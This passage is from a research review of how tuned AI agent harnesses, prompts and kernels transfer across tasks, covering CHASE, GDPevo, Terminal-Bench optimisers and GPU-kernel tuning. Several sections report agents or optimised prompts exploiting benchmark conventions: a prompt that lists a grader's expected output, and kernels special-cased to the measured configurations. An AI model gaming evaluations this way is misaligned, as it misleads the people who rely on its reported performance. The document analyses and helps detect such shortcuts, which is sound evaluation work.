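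Some gains abroad don't depend on the source at all. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) gave a coding agent for physical tasks the written skills and lessons from earlier tasks. On twelve target tasks, it scored 7.35 without any experience and 31.78 with experience from the same task. With lessons from related tasks it scored 21.53, and when the same lessons were shuffled so that they came from mismatched tasks, 26.00. The shares of gain kept are

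related: (21.53 − 7.35) / (31.78 − 7.35) ≈ 0.58

mismatched: (26.00 − 7.35) / (31.78 − 7.35) ≈ 0.76

If task similarity mattered much, the related lessons should have helped more. The agent more likely benefited from general advice about working in that environment, which any of the sources could supply.

Studies disagree about how common negative transfer is. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) reports that every automatic method it tested scored below the unmodified agent in at least one of 24 settings (four fields, two harnesses and three backbone models). But the reported standard errors for one backbone are mostly around 5 points, so a method that truly added 5 points everywhere could still show several losses. In *Mem²Evolve* (2026), memory collected on GAIA helped on seven other benchmarks with no reported negative transfer. The paper attributes this partly to retrieving only the memories relevant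 to the current task. HyperAgents' preference for simple models had no such filter. Storing each rule with the conditions under which it worked, as Xu and colleagues recommend, would address the same weakness.

### Company rules and legitimate specialisation

A business task can depend on knowledge that should not transfer. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 24 groups of simulated office tasks, each set in a business with its own database and rules. For example, one company might exclude blacklisted customers from its sales leads, while another has its own expiry date for invoices. Five training tasks in each group reveal parts of the rules, and five test tasks combine them in new ways. The agent writes what it learns into a skill, a file of instructions that a fresh copy of the agent reads before the test.

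For their transfer table, Zhou and colleagues picked one group each from customer relations, business operations and finance. They compared two ways of learning. In the first, the agent saw the correct answers to the training tasks. In the second, it made its own attempts over three rounds and received only scores.

When tuning used correct answers, the strongest cell in every row was on the diagonal, and five of the six cells off the diagonal were negative. The largest loss was 5.0 points, on operations after training on finance. When tuning used scores alone, three of the six were positive and the largest loss was 1.0 point. Training on customer relations added more on finance (5.9 points) than on customer relations (2.6 points). Zhou and colleagues compare the first method to supervised fine-tuning, which overfits, and the second to reinforcement learning, which transfers better. This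 fits the results of Huan and colleagues on mathematics training, but the evidence here is thin. The two methods differ by only two negative cells out of six, each cell is based on five test tasks with three attempts each, and a single group represents each field.

"Overfits" is also a doubtful word for most of these losses. An agent that has learned one company's invoice rules has learned something true and useful, and nobody should expect those rules to help at another company. In Whiteson and colleagues' usage, the agent is fitted rather than overfitted, unless its developers offer it as a better office worker in general. The losses do reveal a practical fault, which is that the agent keeps applying the old rules at a new company, as a good employee would not. Including the company's name in each skill might avoid much of the damage.

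GDPevo also shows a clear case of overfitting on the home tasks. In a group of court administration tasks, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview scored 73.9% when it repeated its training tasks with the new skill. On the five test tasks, it scored 39.8% with the skill and 48.4% without it. The skill had turned details of the training cases into general rules. Several deadlines had been about 30 days away, so the skill set 30 days as the default. Several answers had not included certain fees, so the skill included a rule never to charge them. The tests used the same court system, so an agent that had learned the system's real rules should have improved.

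GDPevo would also allow a test of transfer between companies in the same field. It has four groups in each of its six fields, so a tester could train an agent on one customer-relations group and test it on another. If only the first company's own rules failed to transfer, the agent should still keep some gain in general customer-relations work.

*VERSE* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a harness and the optimiser that wrote it. A harness tuned on software repair could score below a blank one on Terminal-Bench, because it contained the tool conventions of software repair and fixes for failures that occurred there. The optimiser transferred better, much like the experienced meta agents in the hyperagent experiments. Its notes and tools for diagnosing failures still helped it build a harness for the new field.

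### Five ways to write a skill

Zhou and colleagues also asked how much the method of writing the skill matters. They gave two agents the correct training answers and five tools for turning them into a skill. Four of the tools come with existing agent software. The fifth is a one-sentence instruction to the agent to summarise its experience as a skill.

| Method of writing the skill | Gain with GPT-5.5 | Gain with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview |
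|---|---|---|
| One sentence | +15.5 | +5.5 |
| DeepAgents | +13.0 | +5.3 |
| Codex | +12.5 | +4.6 |
| Claude Code | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| OpenCode | +11.1 | +5.4 |

The gains are in percentage points, averaged over all 24 groups. The choice of model clearly mattered more than the choice of method. The single sentence is less clearly the best, because a skill creator gave the same GPT-5.5 agent a gain of 15.1 points in the paper's main experiment.

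This comparison tested the agent only in the group where it had trained. The results show that an agent can learn a company's rules without an elaborate method, but not which method produces skills that do the least harm elsewhere. A transfer table for each of the five methods could show that.

### Two rounds of tuning on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested what happens when new tasks arrive after an agent has been tuned. They used three optimisers. GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt after reviewing the agent's attempts at tasks. Meta Harness edits the harness code. RELAI-VCL can change both the prompt and the code, and it rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already do.

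In the first phase, each optimiser tuned an agent on 12 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agents before any further tuning. They report a combined score for all 22 tasks, which mixes the new tasks with those used for tuning. Since each task had two attempts, the percentages can be converted into numbers of successes and separated:

| Agent | Tuning tasks (24 attempts) | New tasks (20 attempts) | Combined score |
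|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 15 | 10 | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 54.5% |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 68.2% |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 72.7% |

GEPA gained 8.3 points on its tuning tasks but lost 2.3 on the combined score and 15 on the new tasks alone. The cause seems to be overfitting of the narrowest kind, to individual tasks. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and included three lessons named after particular tuning tasks, one of which gave the exact path for a web server's test page. But advice about a web server should be useless on other tasks rather than harmful, and the differences are too small to establish harm. The gain is two attempts and the loss three, or about one standard error.

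The two sets of tasks were also fairly similar. Both came from the same benchmark and carried its "hard" label. The researchers separated them by time limit, with 15 minutes per task in the first set and 30 in the second. Each set mixes subjects, with password recovery and parallel training of neural networks in the first, and code-breaking, computer graphics and DNA assembly in the second. Both sets include a task involving MIPS processors. In the first, the task is to get the game Doom running on one, and in the second it is to write a MIPS interpreter. The experiment is closer to a test on held-out tasks than to one on a different task family, so a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark would pass it.

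Wang and colleagues, who work at RELAI, the company behind RELAI-VCL, conclude that RELAI-VCL transferred best. It had the highest combined score, but Meta Harness had one more success on the new tasks alone. Meta Harness made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished.

In the second phase, each optimiser continued tuning on all 22 tasks. GEPA rose to 72.7% and RELAI-VCL to 77.3%, while Meta Harness fell to 59.1%. By then every test task was also a tuning task, so these scores no longer measure transfer. For example, GEPA's new prompt kept the three earlier lessons and added two more, including one that lists the output text a task's checking program looks for.

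### Transformer designs for molecules and text

Cross-field tests can also make transfer look better than it is. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) had a coding agent improve the design of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The agent ran separate searches on English text, protein sequences and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. Wijaya then trained each design from scratch on the other kinds of data, so only the design carried over.

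Wijaya predicted that most changes would suit only the kind of data on which the agent had found them, with 35% working everywhere. The paper calls this prediction pre-registered, although it names no registry. In the event, all 41 changes transferred with less than 1% degradation. If each had a 35% chance of doing so, the probability of this result would be

0.35^41 ≈ 2 × 10^−19

The calculation treats the 41 changes as independent, but they came from 13 searches that often made similar changes, some of them already well known. The 1% threshold is a more serious problem. The table below shows how much worse each design did than the one found on the same data. Negative figures mean it did better. The last row gives figures for the design from before the search, calculated from the paper's average results.

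| Design | Molecules | Proteins | English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on molecules | – | −0.08% | −0.02% |
| Found on proteins | −0.71% | – | +0.80% |
| Found on English text | +0.05% | −0.15% | – |
| Before the search | +1.7% | +0.2% | +2.7% |

On proteins, the whole search improved the result by only about 0.2%, so a design could lose all of that gain and still pass as universal. The protein column therefore provides almost no evidence about transfer.

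The molecule column has a different weakness. An agent that could change only settings such as the learning rate, and not the design, did better there than the full search. Changing the design therefore brought no clear benefit on molecules against which to compare another design.

That leaves English text, where changes to the design accounted for 81% of the improvement. The design found on molecules did as well there as the one found on text. The design found on proteins was 0.80% worse, so it kept about 70% of the gain:

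(2.7 − 0.80) / 2.7 ≈ 0.70

Even this shortfall may be noise, since the five searches on text differed from one another by up to 1.5%. The two results support the claim that the designs carry over, at least for networks of about 8.6 million parameters trained for five minutes, but much more weakly than 41 successes out of 41 would suggest.

The designs looked specialised, in that those found on the same kind of data resembled one another more than those found on different kinds (*p* = 0.004). Wijaya attributes this to the order in which the agent tried things, not to any special requirements of molecular or text data. Someone who had only read the code might have predicted poor transfer, and testing that prediction required training the designs on other data.

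## Shortcuts that survive a change of tasks: the CHASE experiments

The tests so far changed the tasks, the data or the backbone model. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept all of these fixed and changed how the benchmark presents its tasks. Their method, Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution (CHASE), searches for benchmark-wide shortcuts while it tunes a harness. Held-out tasks cannot expose these shortcuts.

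### Table units in OfficeQA

OfficeQA Full has 246 questions about 697 documents from the U.S. Treasury Bulletin. To use a figure from a table in these documents, an agent often has to know whether the table is in dollars, thousands or millions. About 58% of the questions mention such a scale. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.2% of the unit statements they identified in the documents come directly before a table.

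A tuned harness could exploit this by telling the model to look for units in the line above the table. The rule would work equally well on held-out questions, because their documents have much the same layout, but it could fail on documents that give units in column headings or footnotes. Zhu and colleagues contrast it with an instruction to track the unit of every number, which is useful wherever units matter. The example only illustrates the danger, since they did not find a tuned harness with this rule.

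### How CHASE works

CHASE ran for three rounds on OfficeQA. A full round has five steps:

1. A coding agent called the Proposer studies the scores and logs from 49 tuning questions and writes three new versions of the harness. It cannot change the backbone model, the documents or the scoring.
2. A second agent, the Challenger, makes eight proposals for changing the presentation, for example by renaming files or reordering search results. Its aim is to reduce the new harness's gain over the starting version.
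3. A program rejects any proposal that fails one of seven checks. The question, answer, document contents, tools and scoring must stay the same. The change must also follow a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the question, and the program must be able to repeat it exactly.
4. CHASE tries two of the remaining proposals on another 49 questions. It then tests the more damaging one on 24 fresh questions, since the larger of two losses may be partly luck.
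5. If the harness loses at least 7.5 points of its gain on the fresh questions, the change enters an archive. From then on, CHASE rejects any harness that loses more than 5 points of gain on the tuning questions under an archived change.

The final test uses 76 questions that played no part in the search.

Let *H* and *B* be the scores of the tuned harness and the starting version with the usual presentation, and *H*′ and *B*′ their scores with the changed one. Then:

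gain loss = (*H* − *B*) − (*H*′ − *B*′)

If the change makes the tasks harder by the same amount for both harnesses, the two drops cancel. A negative result means the gain grew. A positive result shows that the gain depends on how the tasks are presented, but the cause may be brittle code rather than a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much of a gain can come from benchmark-wide shortcuts, provided that the archived changes together would remove them all. The limit includes an allowance for sampling error of √(8 ln(4*m*/*α*) / *n*), where *m* is the number of presentations in the archive, *n* is the number of test questions and *α* sets the confidence level. With OfficeQA's two presentations and 76 questions, and *α* = 0.05, it is

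√(8 ln 160 / 76) ≈ 0.73

or 73 percentage points. The guarantee is therefore of no practical use at this sample size, and the case for CHASE rests on its experiments.

### What the Challenger changed in OfficeQA

In the first round, the new harness gained 8.2 points on the tuning questions. After the Challenger's change, it scored 5.1 points below the starting version. On the 24 fresh questions, the gain loss was 14 points.

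The Challenger had proposed moving each table's title, units and notes in front of the table, but the code it supplied instead moved the text of each search result, unaltered, from its usual field into a nested field labelled as table context. The units stayed in the same place within the text, so the experiment shows that the harness was sensitive to the format of search results, not that it relied on the position of the units.

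Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well, which made no further difference to this harness's average score. This was a weak test of the example because most unit statements were already in front of a table. Moving them below the tables would have been a better test.

It is also debatable whether relying on the usual field is a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues accept that a harness may rely on a field's name and nesting if the real tool guarantees them, and this change altered both.

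The 5-point limit can also reject a good harness. One second-round candidate gained 15.3 points with the usual format and 9.2 with the changed one, and CHASE rejected it because its gain shrank by 6.1 points. The harness that CHASE finally chose gained 4.1 points with the usual format and nothing with the changed one. The rejected candidate was better in both formats, at least on the tuning questions.

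### Results on four benchmarks

The main comparison method is HarnessEvolve, which learns from failed attempts and accepts an edit only if it passes checks on quality and performance. Zhu and colleagues ran a shortened version. In the table, each arrow points from the usual presentation to the changed one, and gains are in percentage points over the starting harness.

| Benchmark | Final test, tasks × runs | Starting harness | HarnessEvolve's gain | CHASE's gain |
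|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger | 208 × 3 | 81.9% → 15.2% | 11.7 → 3.0 | 5.3 → 23.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 21 × 5 | 56.2% → 57.1% | 8.6 → 3.8 | 11.4 → 10.5 |
| OfficeQA Full | 76 × 3 | 68.0% → 64.5% | 1.3 → 2.6 | 0.9 → 3.5 |
| FinanceBench | 45 × 5 | 76.9% → 74.7% | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 1.8 |

Syn-Ledger provides the clearest evidence of a benchmark-wide shortcut, because Zhu and colleagues built the shortcuts into it. Each task has twelve ledger documents, two of which contain the amounts needed for the answer. In the usual version, seven-eighths of the needed documents have short, regular filenames, and the same proportion have each of four other telltale features, such as a high place in the search results. In the neutral version, these features don't help identify the right documents.

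HarnessEvolve scored higher than CHASE in the usual version, 93.59% to 87.18%, but lower in the neutral version, 18.27% to 38.30%. HarnessEvolve's gain loss was 8.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 14.9. Its gain on held-out tasks therefore came largely from features those tasks shared with the tuning tasks.

Tuning does not explain most of HarnessEvolve's fall from 93.59% to 18.27%, since the starting harness also fell, by 67 points. The neutral version is also harder to search. In every task, one of the two needed records is in the second part of its file, which takes an extra call to open, and the agent can make only six such calls. CHASE's advantage may therefore come partly from more efficient searching. Its gain also had more room to grow in the neutral version, because the starting harness left only 18 points to gain in the usual one. HarnessEvolve's gain over the starting harness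 shrinks even on the log-odds scale, from 1.17 to 0.22, so the choice of scale does not fully explain its loss.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a software-repair benchmark. The archived change puts the description of the bug between tags and reverses the order of the fields in each command's output. The reported percentages match whole numbers of successes in 21 × 5 = 105 runs:

| Harness | Usual presentation | Changed presentation |
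|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 59 | 60 |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 |

HarnessEvolve's lead over the starting version fell from 9 runs (8.57 points) to 4 (3.81 points). One run of that five-run drop came from the starting version doing better. CHASE's lead fell from 12 runs (11.43 points) to 11 (10.48 points).

The sample is too small to show that HarnessEvolve relied on a shortcut or that CHASE's gain is more robust. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of HarnessEvolve's 4.8-point loss would be about 9.5 points. Comparing results on the same tasks should reduce this error, but there are only 21 tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that the intervals for the differences between the two methods' scores include zero. The sample does support the conclusion that CHASE improved on the starting version with the usual presentation, since the interval for that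 gain runs from 1.9 to 22.9 points.

The search results also show how noisy the gain loss can be. For an earlier CHASE harness, the same change increased the gain by 16 points on one set of ten tasks and reduced it by 16 on another. The change entered the archive because of the second result.

On OfficeQA, both methods' gains over the starting version grew after the change, because the starting version's score fell more than theirs did. The final test therefore gives no sign that HarnessEvolve was using a shortcut there. On OfficeQA Pro V2, which has 90 questions about a separate set of documents, CHASE scored 30.4%, the starting version 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%. The interval for the 6.3-point difference between the two methods is 0.4 to 12.6, but CHASE's lead over the starting version could be noise.

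FinanceBench consists of questions about company filings. The archived change adds a field to each search result stating an offset of −10 lines, but the text and its line numbers stay the same. CHASE led the starting version by three runs out of 225 before the change and four after it, far too few to count as a gain. The field might also mislead an agent that trusts it, so a loss under this change would not necessarily be evidence of a shortcut.

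### Consequences for cross-task tests

Zhu and colleagues came closest to a transfer test when they ran the finished OfficeQA harnesses on all 150 FinanceBench questions. CHASE and the starting version both scored 73.2%, and HarnessEvolve scored 72.5%. Neither method had gained much on OfficeQA, so there was little to transfer. The FinanceBench runs also used a different backbone model, and both benchmarks involve answering questions from financial documents. CHASE has not been tested on a different task family, so any conclusion about what it implies for such tests is an inference.

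A shortcut stops working on a new task family only if the convention it relies on changes too. If a tester puts software repair and mathematics into the same wrapper, a harness tuned to that wrapper's messages could score higher on both without getting better at either kind of work. Two families could also share a grader that favours long answers, or an answer format that the starting version often gets wrong. AIDE²'s reminder about private data splits, which suited several of its outside benchmarks, is a more legitimate example of advice that carries over because tasks share a convention.

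An unfamiliar wrapper can also cause the opposite mistake by hiding a real skill. For example, a harness may look for its test results in a field that has a different name in the new wrapper.

To detect either problem, a tester can run the target family with two presentations and calculate the gain loss. For example, if a repair-tuned harness gained 6 points on mathematics in the original wrapper but only 1 point with the same information in another format, most of the gain would depend on the wrapper. The comparison needs four scores instead of two, so if the runs are independent, measuring the gain loss as precisely as a single gain takes about twice as many tasks.

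### Held-out configurations for GPU kernels

A system can also overfit to the settings in which the tester measures it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up GPU kernels for 22 tasks. Ten were scientific computing tasks from *Metal-Sci* (2026), Gallego's earlier benchmark, and twelve were new cryptography tasks. For each task, a model repeatedly rewrote a kernel, and a search program kept a new version only if it scored higher on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes. Gallego then tested the best-scoring kernel on a configuration the search had not measured.

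The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of them gave wrong results or little or no speedup. In the table, the starting kernel's speed is 1.

| Reason for the failure | Kernels | Example: measured → held-out speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast code only for the measured configurations | 9 | 8.14 → 0.90 |
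| Errors in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 → wrong results |
| A method suited to the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 → 1.02 |
| No room for a speedup on the held-out configuration | 2 | 1.40 → 1.01 |

The last two are not overfitting, which leaves 14 of the 53. Nobody had told the models to exploit the test. In the 8.14 example, every measured configuration set one parameter to 2, and Opus wrote a special path for that value and left slower code for other values.

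Reading the code would not catch every case. In another kernel, Opus rewrote a shared routine and doubled the speed on the measured configurations. The held-out configuration used the routine fifteen times per thread instead of three, so the processor ran out of registers and the kernel slowed to about a third of its starting speed.

A held-out configuration is useful only if the model can't anticipate it. Three task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake, and four winning kernels contained code written specifically for it. These kernels passed, so the count of 16 understates the problem. Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, the special-case code disappeared, and one model's held-out result on one task fell from 2.31 to 0.68. The number of passes hardly changed, with seven of nine passing with the disclosure and eight of nine without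 it.

These figures show that the problem exists but don't establish how common it is. Gallego used one type of chip and ran one search for each combination of task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one produced a similar loss through a different shortcut, and one earlier win did not recur. The reasons in the table also depend partly on judgement. Claude Fable 5 assigned them, and a second automated review agreed in 15 of 21 cases.

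*FastKernels* (2026) reports a related failure when the code around a kernel changes. Of 71 large kernels that had beaten the production versions, 26 failed correctness tests once agents had also written the smaller kernels inside them.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether a tuned strategy still works when another agent receives only a short description of it. An explorer agent trained models and used their scores on validation data to decide what to try next. A second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received the summary and the training data but not the validation data. A summary this short can hold a choice of model and training settings, but not the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

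The CHASE experiments tested this on eight datasets, covering tasks such as image classification and language modelling. Given a 32-token description, the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. With no description, it matched only the explorer's first attempt.

The mathematical argument is that a short message can lead to only a limited number of models. If there are *M* possible messages and *n* validation examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every resulting model's validation accuracy is within

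√(ln(2*M*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

of its accuracy on new data from the same source. In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. With up to 50 attempts, the first seven improvements can fall in about 14 million different patterns. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin for the seventh is then 4.7 points, at 95% confidence for all seven together. Explorers with this limited feedback did at least as well on fresh data as those that saw full scores.

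To see whether the prompt test can detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The explorers overfitted blatantly, often by training on the validation examples, so the test may be less reliable in subtler cases.

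Limiting a strategy's description to 32 tokens would not detect a shortcut that works across a whole benchmark. "Look for units in the line above the table" and SteP's rule for the addresses of Reddit profiles both fit easily within that limit, and a reproducer given either rule would get the same gain on the same benchmark. A convention that holds for every task in a benchmark is usually quick to describe, so a short description is no evidence that a strategy will work elsewhere.

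| Check | What changes | Overfitting it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | The presentation of the same tasks | Benchmark-wide shortcuts that rest on presentation | Conventions that the Challenger does not vary; skill limited to one task family |
| Held-out configurations | The settings of the same task | Fit to the measured settings | Shortcuts that also work in the held-out setting |
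| Short prompts | The amount of information passed to a new agent | Fit to particular validation examples | Any shortcut that takes few words to state |
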